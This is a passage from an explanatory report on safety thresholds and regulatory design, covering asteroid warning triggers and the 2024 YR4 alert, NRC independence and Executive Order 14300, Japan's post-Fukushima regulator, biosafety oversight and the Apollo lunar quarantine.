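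An owner can dismiss a risk piece by piece by comparing each part with the limit for the whole, much as an agency could use a probability cut-off to dismiss hazards one at a time. In 1985 the NRC's advisers supported a partial remedy, under which no single issue should account for more than about 10 percent of the risk a goal allows. Their earlier draft had also set separate limits on core damage and on the release that might follow, so that an owner could not rely on one favourable estimate.

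A limit is of little use if nobody has defined what it measures. In its 1986 statement, the NRC suggested that a "large release" of radioactivity should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but it did not define "large". Staff worked on a definition for years. In 1993 they reported that any definition would make the guideline far stricter than the health goals it was supposed to represent, and the commissioners let them stop.

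The remaining weakness is that exceeding a limit may have no consequence. When NRC staff tested the 1983 goals against a few past decisions, they found the two generally consistent, but this depended on how they applied the goals and handled the uncertainties. Goals that flexible will seldom force an agency to do something it had not already decided to do. The Dutch standards have more effect because the law specifies who must act and by when. A national inspection published in 2011 found that about a third of the main flood defences did not meet the standards of the time. Nobody had to leave the land behind them, but the failing defences went onto a list of dikes to strengthen with public money.

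## Setting the trigger for a warning or a response

Dutch law sets a trigger for when to start strengthening a dike. Asteroid scientists have agreed on three triggers, one for issuing a warning and two for starting a response, and recorded a reason for each. In January 2025, an asteroid met the trigger for a warning.

### Two bodies and their link to the United Nations

In 2013 the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space endorsed recommendations for an international response to dangerous asteroids. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) now carry them out. In February 2025 IAWN had 61 signatories from 28 countries, including space agencies, observatories and independent astronomers. The European Space Agency (ESA) chaired SMPAG, which had 19 members at the time, according to its *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space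 Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025).

IAWN operates independently of the UN but relies on it to reach governments. It sends each warning to SMPAG's chair and to the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs in Vienna, which forwards it to all member states and also acts as SMPAG's secretariat. IAWN's signatories also inform their own governments under national rules.

### Three triggers and the reasons for them

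SMPAG accepted the triggers at a meeting in Vienna on 1 February 2017.

| Action | Chance of impact | Size | Time until impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN issues a warning | Above 1 percent | Above 10 metres | Any |
| Planning on the ground begins | Above 10 percent | Above 20 metres | Within 20 years |
| SMPAG starts planning missions | Above 1 percent | Above 50 metres | Within 50 years |

SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* describes the 1 percent threshold for warnings as "a compromise between not being overly alarmist and not warning too late". It adds that governments and individuals can understand such a number, and that a warning shows that IAWN is working. The last reason is a good one for any body that may go decades without a disaster, because a network that never sends a warning may not discover that its contact list is out of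 date. The minimum size for a warning is 10 metres because most larger objects could send a blast or fragments to the ground.

Planning on the ground starts later, when the chance of impact reaches 10 percent. By then scientists can work out the "risk corridor", the strip of the Earth's surface where the asteroid could hit. SMPAG set the minimum size at 20 metres because the Chelyabinsk asteroid of 2013 did surprising damage, although that asteroid was about 18 metres wide and would itself fall just below the limit.

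Space missions ideally have several decades of warning, so SMPAG starts planning them at a lower impact probability and up to 50 years ahead. The first spacecraft would probably attach a radio transponder to the asteroid so that astronomers could track it more precisely. Nobody would launch a mission against an object 10 to 20 metres across.

Both responses deal with the same hazard, but one starts at a tenth of the probability that triggers the other. A response that takes longer to prepare has to begin when less is known. The cost-loss rule also supports the difference, since a few months of design work cost little compared with the destruction of a city. However, SMPAG gave its reasons without publishing such a calculation.

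Astronomers usually have to judge a newly discovered asteroid's size from its brightness, because it appears only as a point of light. The triggers therefore pair each size with an absolute magnitude, a measure of brightness in which smaller numbers mean brighter objects. The magnitude for 50 metres is 26, which assumes a dark asteroid that reflects only 3 percent of the light it receives. If the asteroid reflects 20 percent, the same magnitude means a width of only about 20 metres. SMPAG's members thus accepted that they would sometimes plan a mission against an asteroid too small to need one.

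The trigger also determines how often warnings occur. If warnings are issued at a 1 percent chance of impact, about 99 in 100 should end without one, so warnings will be 100 times as common as impacts. Farnocchia (2025), in *Potential impactor 2024 YR4*, applied this to asteroids about 60 metres wide, which hit the Earth roughly once in 5,000 years. One should reach a 1 percent chance of impact about every 50 years. A 0.1 percent trigger would produce a warning every 5 years, and a 10 percent trigger would produce one every 500 years.

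Smaller asteroids hit Earth more often. If asteroids over 10 metres hit once a decade and telescopes found all of them in time, IAWN would issue about ten warnings a year. It has issued only one warning so far, partly because telescopes miss most small asteroids. Two new telescopes should increase discoveries about tenfold, although they may also rule out many threats sooner. IAWN may then have to reconsider the 10-metre limit.

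### The case of 2024 YR4

On 27 December 2024 a telescope in Chile found an asteroid that had passed the Earth two days earlier, at about twice the distance of the Moon. NASA's Center for Near-Earth Object Studies (CNEOS) in California, ESA's Near-Earth Objects Coordination Centre, and NEODyS, an independent service in Italy, calculated about a 0.05 percent chance that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. Such a probability normally falls quickly as more observations come in, but this one kept rising.

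Borzych (2025), in *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, reconstructed what happened next from 36 interviews and about 900 emails. Around 21 January, CNEOS put the chance of impact at 0.5 percent, while ESA's centre put it at 0.99 percent and NEODyS at 0.89 percent. If each centre had published on its own, one might have announced that the risk had crossed the 1 percent threshold while another was reporting half that risk. Specialists from all three met on 22 and 23 January to compare how they weighted the observations. They agreed that small differences were acceptable but that all three centres should cross 1 percent at the same time, which they did on 27 January.

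NASA notified other American agencies on the evening of 28 January, in a message that included the sentence "This is not an exercise." IAWN sent its first formal warning to the UN office and SMPAG on 29 January, when the probability of impact was 1.3 percent. The office passed the warning to the 193 member states the next day.

IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) estimated the asteroid's width at 40 to 90 metres and said that blast damage could reach 50 kilometres from the impact. The risk corridor ran from the eastern Pacific across northern South America, the Atlantic and Africa to South Asia. The warning also told governments that telescopes could observe the asteroid until early April and then not again until June 2028. By April the probability of impact might rise to a couple of tens of percent, but it was more likely to fall back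 below 1 percent.

The estimated chance of impact peaked on 18 February, at 3.1 percent according to CNEOS, 2.8 percent according to ESA's centre and 2.3 percent according to NEODyS. New observations began to lower it that evening. By 21 February it was below 1 percent, and on 24 February IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) put it at 0.004 percent and reported no significant chance of an impact in the next century. The James Webb Space Telescope later measured the asteroid at about 60 metres.

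### Why the probability rose before it collapsed

Suppose the asteroid's possible positions on the date of the possible impact are spread evenly along a line a million kilometres long. The Earth is about 13,000 kilometres wide and lies on the line, so it covers 1.3 percent of it. New observations then rule out half of the line. If the Earth is in the half that remains, it now covers 2.6 percent of the possible positions, and the probability of impact has doubled. If it is in the other half, the probability falls to zero.

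At the peak, ESA explained the rise in this way and called it an expected result of learning more about the orbit. Scientists still had no reason to publish a higher figure at the start, because the chance of a rise was balanced by the chance of a fall. In the example, the Earth is equally likely to be in either half, so the figure will become either 2.6 percent or zero, which average 1.3 percent. The figure typically rises and then collapses for an asteroid that passes close to the Earth, but nobody knew in January that 2024 YR4 would stay close enough for the rise to continue.

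The same reasoning limits how often an alarm can escalate. For the probability in the example to pass 10 percent, the Earth must still be on the line after it has been halved three times, which happens one time in eight. More generally, if the present probability is p, the chance that it ever reaches a higher value q is at most p/q. If a fifth of all asteroids at 1 percent later reached 10 percent, at least 2 percent of them would hit, so the 1 percent figure would have been too low.

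The estimate on 27 January was 1.2 percent, and the chance that it would later reach 3.1 percent was at most 39 percent. The February peak was therefore not very surprising, and it did not show that anyone had made a mistake. The same limit helps an institution plan its workload, because no more than 1 in 10 warnings issued at 1 percent should ever reach the trigger for planning on the ground.

After an Earth impact was ruled out, the asteroid could still hit the Moon. The chance of a lunar impact in 2032 rose to 3.8 percent and then, after the last observation of 2025, in May, to 4.3 percent. The triggers do not cover the Moon. IAWN's *22nd Meeting of the Steering Committee* (2026) records a decision that lunar impacts do not require formal alerts, though IAWN may take further steps if one threatens people on the Moon. The Webb telescope observed the asteroid again in February 2026, and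 on 5 March IAWN reported that the chance had dropped to zero.

### The Torino scale

Astronomers use the Torino scale to tell the public how seriously to take an asteroid. The scale runs from 0 to 10 and combines the probability of an impact with the damage it would do. An international working group adopted it in Turin in 1999. The asteroid 2024 YR4 reached level 1 at the end of December, as two or three asteroids do each year. On 27 January it rose to level 3, which means at least a 1 percent chance of a collision that could destroy a local area. Only Apophis, in 2004, has been rated higher.

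In 2005 astronomers changed the scale's wording but kept the calculations. Levels 2 to 4 had originally described asteroids as "meriting concern". Rayl (2005) reports that the new description was "meriting attention by astronomers, and not necessarily the public". According to Astronomy's *Impact risk scale revised*, the public now needs to take notice only if the chance of regional damage within a decade is above 1 in 100. The rewording was an easy way to reduce false alarms, since most asteroids at the lower levels turn out to be harmless.

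A scale with steps can make a small disagreement look large. In December the three centres' estimates for 2024 YR4 differed by less than 20 percent, but two of them rated the asteroid level 1 and the third, CNEOS, rated it level 0. CNEOS notes that the level also does not reflect the time left before an impact, but a space agency needs to know whether it has 8 years or 80. The scale is therefore useful for informing the public but a poor substitute for SMPAG's triggers.

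### Mission planning that did not start

The asteroid 2024 YR4 appeared to meet the conditions for planning a space mission by the end of January. The probability of impact was above 1 percent, the possible impact was less than eight years away, and the best estimate of the asteroid's width was over 50 metres. The range of width estimates started at 40 metres, but the asteroid still met the size condition under the brightness rule, because its magnitude of about 24 was much brighter than the limit of 26.

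SMPAG met on 5 and 6 February and decided that it was too early to act. It planned to follow the case and reconsider around the end of April, when astronomers would have collected nearly all the observations they could get before 2028. Borzych defends the decision, arguing that the thresholds are guidance rather than orders and that waiting would have caused little delay.

The threat disappeared within three weeks, as the planners had thought likely. But if it had persisted, a three-month delay could have mattered. NASA engineers later calculated that a reconnaissance spacecraft could in theory leave in December 2025 and arrive before the asteroid's next pass in 2028. Brent Barbee, who led the analysis, said nobody can yet prepare such a mission so quickly. If three more months of preparation would have raised the chance of a successful deflection by 5 percentage points, and an impact would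 cost $20 billion, then at an impact probability of 1.3 percent the head start was worth $13 million (0.013 × 0.05 × $20 billion). Early design studies costing less than this would have been worth starting at once.

The planners had behaved differently in CNEOS's *Hypothetical Asteroid Impact Exercise*, in which an invented asteroid had a 1.6 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2041. SMPAG began work immediately after the warning, although the possible impact was more than 16 years away. Three months later, when the probability had risen to 18 percent, it recommended that agencies begin designing missions as soon as possible.

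Borzych recommends changing the exercises and guidance to match what happened in practice. If SMPAG intends to wait for the end of an observing season, its trigger should include that condition, with an exception for asteroids that could hit within a few years. Otherwise the members must decide each time whether to follow their own rule, and a trigger is supposed to prevent that hesitation.

### Agreeing how to end the alarm

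The triggers of 2017 did not include a rule for ending a warning. IAWN's steering committee added one on 4 February 2025, six days after the first notice. According to IAWN (2025), the committee would send another formal notice in any of three cases:

- The probability rose above 10 percent, the trigger for planning on the ground.
- It fell below 1 percent, in which case the notice would be an "all clear".
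- It was still above 1 percent when the asteroid faded from view, so that governments had the last available figures for the years until 2028.

An all-clear matters because governments that have started to prepare need to know when to stop, and the people who prompted them to prepare are the natural ones to tell them. The third notice would have been useful because a government that heard nothing after April could not otherwise have known whether the danger had passed or the telescopes had lost sight of the asteroid.

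A rule that starts and ends an alarm at the same number can produce a series of contradictory messages. An estimate of 0.9 percent can have up to a 90 percent chance of climbing back above 1 percent, while an estimate of 0.004 percent has at most a 0.4 percent chance. After the estimate fell below the threshold on about 21 February, IAWN avoided the problem by waiting for further observations to confirm the drop. A written rule could do the same by ending the alarm only below 0.1 percent, for example, which would limit the chance of a second warning to 10 percent.

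### Lessons from the calculations and the publicity

The three centres used different methods, so each could check the others' results. Having three centres also protected the system against the loss of one. On 8 January wildfires forced NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which houses CNEOS, to close its buildings and shut down its servers. CNEOS kept working, largely because Farnocchia could calculate orbits from his home in Idaho. Borzych calls his help critical but "singular", meaning that the centre depended on one person.

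The three centres were not fully independent, because they all used the same observations and a bad measurement could mislead all of them. About 20 percent of the data on 2024 YR4 arrived in an old format with no space for error estimates, and some observers used outdated star catalogues. Analysts excluded the worst data or gave it less weight. They also asked for observations from two or three telescopes at a time, because an error from a single telescope might go undetected.

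NASA and ESA coordinated what they told the public. According to notes from a later meeting (IAWN, 2025), Richard Moissl, who heads ESA's planetary defence office, said that resolving the discrepancies before publishing had kept the message clear. This worked well because the possible impact was almost eight years away, but a week of comparing results would be too long for an asteroid due in ten days. Publishing one figure can also hide disagreement. The final notice gave the peak as 3.1 percent and left out the other centres' 2.8 and 2.3. The omission did no harm because no trigger lay between those numbers, but it would have mattered if the centres' estimates had been 9 and 11 percent, on either side of a trigger.

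The coordination had gaps. ESA published some information before NASA, whose staff needed approval from their superiors, and a few news outlets concluded that NASA was not involved. CNEOS suggested pre-approving the release of basic facts, such as the current probability and the size estimate. A newspaper also made an error that neither agency could prevent. It redrew an amateur scientist's fairly accurate online map of the risk corridor to cross several countries that were not on the original.

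### The radar operators' holiday

Radar might have resolved the case of 2024 YR4 before the public heard of it. Radar measures an asteroid's distance far more precisely than an ordinary telescope, but only while the asteroid is close. NASA's Goldstone radar in California could have observed 2024 YR4 until about 29 December, but its three operators were away for the holidays and no system existed to text them. Lance Benner, who leads NASA's radar work on asteroids, thought that with an alert by 28 December they would probably have detected it. Combined with other observations, the result could have reduced the probability of impact to almost nothing. Borzych considers this unlikely in practice, because the asteroid's importance was not yet clear and time was short. Astronomers who study what asteroids are made of also missed their best opportunity to observe it with an infrared telescope in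 Hawaii, because nobody had told them about it by 2 January.

This suggests a fourth trigger, set well below 1 percent, for requesting better data from specialists without alarming anyone else. A text message costs almost nothing, so the cost-loss rule justifies sending one even when the chance of an impact is tiny. IAWN tried an automated alert in April 2025, when another asteroid briefly reached Torino level 1. Such messages still have to be rare enough that people read them even on a holiday like Christmas.

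### Naming who must act

The warning trigger sets one probability and one size, and makes IAWN responsible for sending one message to two recipients when both conditions are met. An official can tell within minutes whether they are met, and outsiders can check. A rule that told agencies to "consider appropriate measures if the risk becomes significant" would let each agency wait for another to act first. Extra levels would not necessarily help, because each added threshold is another number the centres could disagree on. Writing down the reason for a trigger also makes it easier to revise. If someone shows that 15-metre asteroids can do serious damage, SMPAG's members will know which of their assumptions was wrong.

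By this standard, the trigger for planning on the ground is the weakest of the three. It provides that planning "should begin" above 10 percent but does not name who must begin it. The risk corridor for 2024 YR4 crossed three continents, and each country along it could reasonably have expected another to take the lead. A better trigger would have the UN office ask the civil protection agency of every country in the corridor for an evacuation plan by a fixed date.

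No real asteroid has tested this trigger since SMPAG adopted it. IAWN's steering committee has discussed an exercise for the May 2027 planetary defence conference in Montreal, with an impact probability above 10 percent so that emergency services would have to take part.

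## Giving the body powers and independence

The space agencies in SMPAG can recommend a mission to deflect an asteroid, but they cannot order anyone to launch it. Advice may be enough for asteroids, because nobody gains from an impact. A body that oversees reactor companies or government laboratories will sometimes have to stop people who have money, careers or national prestige at stake. Its founders must decide whether its decisions are binding, where in the government it belongs, who pays for it and who can overrule it.

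### Four choices

An advisory body is easy to set up and can speak freely, and it leaves the decision with a minister whom voters can remove, but the minister can ignore its advice. Applicants pay attention to a body with binding powers before they have spent much money, but that body must give them hearings, reasons for its decisions and a right of appeal, all of which take time.

A regulator inside the ministry that promotes a technology hears about new designs early, and one minister can weigh the benefits against the danger. But that minister's reputation usually depends on the programme going ahead. An outside regulator avoids this conflict but has the opposite bias, because the public will blame it for an accident and give it no credit for cheap electricity.

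If companies pay fees for their safety reviews, taxpayers don't have to, and the regulator's income grows with its workload. But the fees are a heavy burden on small companies. In 2025 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) charged developers of advanced reactors a reduced rate of $148 per staff hour, less than half its usual rate. Even at the reduced rate, a review that took 50,000 hours would cost $7.4 million. Funding the reviews from the general budget removes this burden, but then they compete for money with everything else the government pays for.

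Someone must be able to correct a regulator when it is wrong. If a court or minister overrules it in writing, there is a record that others can criticise. But if a president can dismiss the regulator's members, they may guess what he wants and do it, leaving no record of his influence.

### The American split of 1974

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both encouraging civilian nuclear power and keeping it safe. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026), a history written for a group that favours energy innovation, describes an early conflict between the two duties. In 1956 a company wanted to build Fermi 1, a new type of reactor, about 30 miles from Detroit. The AEC's chairman told Congress that he had already agreed to attend the groundbreaking, although his staff had not finished the safety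 review. The AEC then granted the construction permit, even though its expert committee had found too little information to conclude that the reactor could run safely. After the plant reached full power, 2 of its 103 fuel assemblies melted, but no radiation escaped.

Utilities were also unhappy with the AEC, because licensing had slowed. As reactor orders increased during the 1960s, the AEC's caseload grew sixfold while its staff grew by half, so each employee had four times as much work. The average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970. Utilities wanted faster licences, the AEC's other critics wanted stricter rules, and few people trusted the agency to choose between them. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 gave the job of promoting nuclear power to a new research agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy, and the job of regulating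 safety to the NRC.

A new agency can keep the habits of the one it replaced. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission reported that "some of the old AEC promotional philosophy" survived in key NRC offices just below the top. The NRC then became much stricter and issued eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978. In a 1994 survey of plant employees by consultants, 41 percent reported retribution by the NRC for refusing its requests. Several utilities paid for the survey, but the NRC's own inspector general agreed a year later that inspectors lacked a clear idea of how to focus on the issues that mattered most for safety.

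In 1997 congressional auditors made the opposite criticism, that the NRC tolerated declining performance at some plants. Longstreth and colleagues write that the NRC seemed "both captured and capricious" to Congress. In 1998 a senator threatened to cut the NRC's budget by a third unless it based its oversight on risk. The NRC's chair replied that it was already working on this, and in 2000 it introduced a system that grades each problem by its importance for safety. Both the industry and a former head of the Union of Concerned Scientists' nuclear safety project praised the new system.

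### Japan's regulator before and after Fukushima

Until 2012 Japan's main nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. The Nuclear Safety Commission, in the Cabinet Office, was supposed to check the agency's work.

After the Fukushima meltdowns, Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission under the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa. In July 2012 it called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO. The tsunami had caused a long loss of all electrical power. The commission found that regulators had told operators they need not plan for this because it was so unlikely, and had then asked the operators to write the justification. It also found that regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami that reached the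 level of the site could cut off all power.

The ministry's conflict of interest cannot fully explain the regulatory failure, because the Nuclear Safety Commission was outside the ministry and also failed. Both bodies depended on the industry for much of their technical knowledge.

According to Eco-Business' *Fukushima disaster was man-made, investigation finds*, parliament passed a law on 20 June 2012, before the full findings were ready, to replace both bodies with a single new regulator, and Kurokawa complained that the cabinet had settled its plan before his commission finished. The Nuclear Regulation Authority opened that September, attached to the Environment Ministry but run by its own commissioners.

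The new authority can order a company to modify or stop using a reactor that no longer meets the latest standards. It used this power to order utilities to respond when geologists found that an eruption of Mount Daisen could drop more volcanic ash than plant designers had assumed.

The authority still does not rigorously check utilities' estimates of reactor risk, according to *A Proposed Hierarchical Safety Goal Framework for Japan* (Zheng, Narukawa and colleagues, 2026), which was co-written by Toyoshi Fuketa, a former chair of the authority. Japanese utilities estimate that their reactors' core damage frequencies are between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 per year. The authority mostly makes general comments on these estimates, and Japan has few specialists who could check them rigorously. A regulator that can close a reactor but cannot check the owner's risk estimates depends on the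 owner to tell it when closing might be necessary.

### Executive Order 14300

On 23 May 2025 President Trump ordered an overhaul of the NRC. In *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), he argued that it had tried to protect Americans from "the most remote risks" while ignoring the harm of doing without nuclear power. Companies completed 133 of the reactors that the United States authorised between 1954 and 1978. Only two of the reactors that the NRC has authorised since then have entered commercial operation.

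The order requires the NRC to make a final decision on any new reactor within 18 months and caps fees to enforce the deadline. It also requires the NRC to cut staff, though the licensing offices may grow. The NRC must shrink its expert advisory committee to the legal minimum and rewrite its regulations by 23 November 2026. It must do this with a team from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the president's cost-cutting office. The order also directs the NRC to reconsider the ALARA rule for radiation, which the agency has since proposed to abolish.

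The best argument for the order is that a safety regulator considers only some of the effects of its decisions. If it refuses a reactor and a utility burns coal instead, nobody counts the deaths from the pollution against the regulator. Congress had accepted a version of this argument in 2024, when large majorities of both parties told the NRC not to limit the benefits of nuclear energy unnecessarily.

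The number of reactors is weaker evidence. Utilities had stopped ordering reactors by 1978, before Three Mile Island. By 2010 they had applied to build 28 new ones, but a recession and cheap shale gas made most of them unprofitable. Congress sets the NRC's budget, and fees then recover most of it, so a longer review mainly affects who pays rather than how much the agency can spend. This weakens Trump's other argument, that hourly fees reward the NRC for slow reviews.

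Reviews have become faster. Longstreth and colleagues report that the NRC finished its technical review of a reactor in Kemmerer, Wyoming, in 18 months, nine months early and 11 percent under budget. The order can't be the only reason, because the NRC had already approved another new design, the Hermes 2 test reactor, ahead of schedule in November 2024.

Critics say the order threatens the NRC's independence. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat who supports nuclear power, objected to the presence of DOGE staff and to Trump's dismissal of a commissioner, Christopher Hanson. The law that created the NRC provides for removing commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and Hanson said that Trump had given no cause. A separate order requires the White House to review the NRC's draft rules, so the agency can no longer publish early drafts for comment.

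A less noticed provision of the order partly reverses the 1974 split. If the Department of Energy or the Defense Department has tested a reactor design and found that it works safely, the order tells the NRC not to revisit the risks that department has already addressed. Because the Department of Energy promotes new reactors, an agency would again be both promoting reactors and doing part of the safety review. Longstreth and colleagues, who support much of the reform, say the department's approval will not be enough for a commercial licence. They also note that a start-up facing bankruptcy has a reason to take larger risks with its first reactor, which makes the NRC's own checks more important.

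The order has not ended the NRC's independence, because the commissioners still decide on every licence. But a commissioner who wants to refuse one now knows that they could be removed, as Hanson was. It will become clear how independent the commissioners still are when they have to decide on a reactor that the White House wants and their staff think is unsafe.

### Asilomar and the DNA committee

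In biology, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) has had a double role much like the AEC's, since it funds a large share of American medical research and also oversees the dangerous part of it.

In the early 1970s scientists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another. Some of them feared that bacteria carrying new genes might cause cancer or spread resistance to antibiotics. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to hold off on certain experiments, and in February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume if researchers matched containment to the estimated danger, but that the riskiest experiments should wait.

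The NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee first met the day after Asilomar ended. In 1976 the NIH issued guidelines that set four levels of physical containment and banned some experiments. The guidelines applied to anyone with NIH funding. Companies could ignore them, but most chose to follow them. In 1977 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, made them compulsory for every laboratory in the city.

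The NIH relaxed the guidelines in 1978 and several more times in the early 1980s, as evidence accumulated that the weakened bacteria used in laboratories survive poorly in the human gut. Most experiments then needed only a local committee's approval, or no approval at all. The national committee turned to reviewing gene therapy trials, but the Food and Drug Administration already had the legal power to stop a trial. In 1997 the NIH took away the committee's power to approve trials, and in 2019 it ended the committee's case-by-case reviews.

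This is probably the best example of a precaution that officials loosened as they learned more. It helped that researchers could do so many of the safe experiments. If they have done 10 million without causing an epidemic, the chance of one is less than 3 in 10 million per experiment by the 3/n rule. The rule assumes that the experiments are alike, though, so the clean record is weak evidence about the risk of experiments that aim to make a virus spread more easily.

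### Gain-of-function research

In 2011 two research groups, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. This was gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities. Supporters hoped the work would help prevent a pandemic by helping them recognise a dangerous strain in nature, while opponents thought the altered virus could escape and start one.

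In October 2014, after several accidents in government laboratories that year, the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause initially halted 21 projects, and the NIH later exempted 10 of them. The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services set up a review by experts from across the department. Before the NIH funded any proposal that could create an enhanced version of a potential pandemic pathogen, these experts were to examine it.

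Only three projects had reached these reviewers by early 2023. That could mean very little work of this kind takes place, or that the NIH referred too little of it. The reviewers could not tell which, because they saw only what the NIH sent them. The NIH had decided, for instance, that coronavirus research it funded in Wuhan did not meet the definition. The department also kept the reviewers' names secret, so outsiders could not judge whether they were independent.

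In May 2024, the White House published a policy meant to close these gaps. It covered more pathogens and every federal agency that funds such work, and it required scientists and their universities to identify risky projects before the funding agency looked at them. It still did not cover work done without federal money.

The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which required agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research at least until a new policy was ready. Violators could lose federal research money for up to five years. The order gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, but the deadline passed in early September 2025 without a replacement.

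A suspension is the safest choice if the experiments are as dangerous as their opponents believe. But if it lasts until officials finish writing a rule, the officials have little reason to hurry, and scientists cannot tell in advance what evidence would let them resume.

### The Apollo quarantine

On paper, the officials responsible for protecting the Earth from lunar germs had some of the strongest powers in this field. The astronomer Carl Sagan warned in 1962 that astronauts might bring back deadly organisms (Carter, *Moon Rocks and Moon Germs*, 2001). The Public Health Service (PHS) could quarantine anything that might carry disease into the country. In 1965 the PHS told NASA that it would refuse entry to returning astronauts if they took only the precautions of earlier flights, according to NASA's *When Biospheres Collide* (2015).

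In 1966 NASA set up the Interagency Committee on Back Contamination, chaired by David Sencer of the Public Health Service. Six of its eleven members came from NASA, and its rules specified no voting procedure (Pugel 2017, *Restricted by Whom?*). NASA regarded the committee as advisory, but the health and agriculture departments had legal powers of their own, and NASA worried that one of those departments could stop a Moon landing.

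After more than 18 months of negotiation, the agencies signed an agreement on 24 August 1967. The regulators promised not to take any action affecting the lunar programme unless the agencies on the committee unanimously recommended it. NASA was one of those agencies, so it could veto any attempt to stop the programme. In return, NASA promised to consult the committee before doing anything that might weaken containment, unless the safety of the mission required it.

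A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the regulators gave up. Suppose four outside agencies judge independently. Each recognises a real danger 90% of the time and raises a false alarm 10% of the time when there is no danger. NASA agrees to a halt 10% of the time when the danger is real, and never when there is no danger.

| Who must agree to a halt | Chance of a halt if the danger is real | Chance of a needless halt |
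|---|---|---|
| Any one outside agency | Over 99.9 percent | 34 percent |
| Three of the four outside agencies | 95 percent | 0.4 percent |
| All five, including NASA | 7 percent | 0 |

NASA fairly objected to the first rule, which would have stopped about a third of harmless missions. The second rule would have addressed most of that objection and still caught nearly every real danger.

The first big dispute was over the landing. The committee wanted the recovery ship to lift the capsule from the Pacific unopened, with the crew inside, and seal it in a van. NASA's engineers replied that the cabin would quickly overheat, and that waves could swing the capsule against the side of the ship. They also calculated that the load on the crane could reach 44,000 pounds, well above its safe limit of 32,000. A filter on the air vents would have cut the flow of air by 83 percent unless NASA added a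 much more powerful fan.

In 1966 the committee accepted that the hatch would be opened at sea, but in February 1968 it changed its mind and again asked for a filter. Wolf Vishniac, a biologist on the committee, suggested that Navy swimmers attach a filter and a powered fan from outside. NASA thought this too dangerous for the swimmers. By April 1969 Vishniac had concluded that Apollo was "moving at a pace which we can not stop". That month Sencer wrote to NASA's head that opening the capsule in the water violated the idea of containment, but then agreed to it on condition that the crew cleaned the cabin carefully.

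NASA's safety argument was serious, but it would not settle the matter if the aim were to minimize expected deaths. If lifting the capsule had a 1-in-100 chance of killing all three astronauts, the expected loss was 0.03 deaths. Opening the hatch was then better only if the chance of releasing something that would kill a billion people was below about 1 in 33 billion. Nobody in 1969 could have justified an estimate that low. But the same reasoning would have justified cancelling the flight, which is a familiar problem with weighing tiny probabilities of enormous losses.

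In May 1969, the committee's team inspected the laboratory in Houston that would receive the crew and samples, and listed the changes it needed. NASA then certified its own repairs, and nobody from the committee went back to check. An official signed the last certificate less than 24 hours before the capsule landed, when the astronauts were already on their way home.

The environmental historian Degroot (2023) found in the archives that the containment had failed repeatedly. Glove boxes and autoclaves (steam sterilisers) cracked, leaked or flooded, and 24 workers had to enter quarantine after exposure to lunar material, according to Deccan Herald's report on his study. Five of them were technicians who found moon dust on film they were handling, according to IFLScience. Tests had revealed the faults in the autoclaves almost a year earlier. Degroot concluded that the quarantine looked like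 a success "only because it was not needed".

The main reason was the schedule. President Kennedy had promised a landing before 1970, and George Mueller, who ran NASA's human spaceflight programme, admitted to Congress that the agency should have recognised the need for the laboratory in 1961 instead of 1964. By 1969, enforcing the committee's demands would have meant delaying a world-famous project over a danger most scientists thought remote. NASA's history suggests that Sencer may not have wanted to be remembered as the man who delayed it.

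Secrecy also helped. Experts at a 1964 conference had agreed that a quarantine was necessary but would probably only slow an organism's escape. NASA still told the public it could protect the planet, and largely hid the leaks. If Congress had known about the autoclaves in 1968, it could have paid for repairs or asked why the work was late.

### Signs of capture and signs of obstruction

A regulator is "captured" when it serves the people it oversees. It obstructs when it prevents useful work without making anyone much safer. Some signs of capture are visible before any accident:

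- Officials commit themselves to a project before the review ends, as the AEC's chairman did with Fermi 1.
- The regulated company writes the reasons for the regulator's decision, as in Japan.
- The project's own managers can veto a halt or decide which cases reach the reviewers.
- Requirements become weaker as a deadline approaches, although nobody has learned anything new about the danger.
- The body relies on the applicant's word that the applicant has fixed a fault.

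The signs of obstruction are different:

- Inspectors demand things that the written rules do not require, and punish people who object.
- Familiar, low-risk cases get the same lengthy review as new designs. Until 2024 the NRC held an in-person hearing on every new reactor application, even if nobody contested it.
- Builders have to redo work because requirements change after construction starts. At the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania, the first reactor took 6 years from construction permit to operating licence. The second took 13, and Three Mile Island happened in between.
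- A ban or pause has no end date and no list of evidence that would lift it.

Slow decisions can result from understaffing as well as inefficiency. The Atomic Energy Commission's waiting times nearly tripled in the late 1960s mainly because it had too few staff, and a fixed deadline would have made its reviews shallower without making them more efficient.

Friendly relations are also hard to interpret. In 1989 a senior NRC official told the industry, "We do not trust you, you do not trust us." In 2026 Rita Baranwal, an executive at a reactor start-up, said that dealing with the agency now "feels like a partnership". She was praising how quickly and thoroughly its staff prepare, which is good for safety. The same words would be worrying if the staff had never made the company change its reactor.

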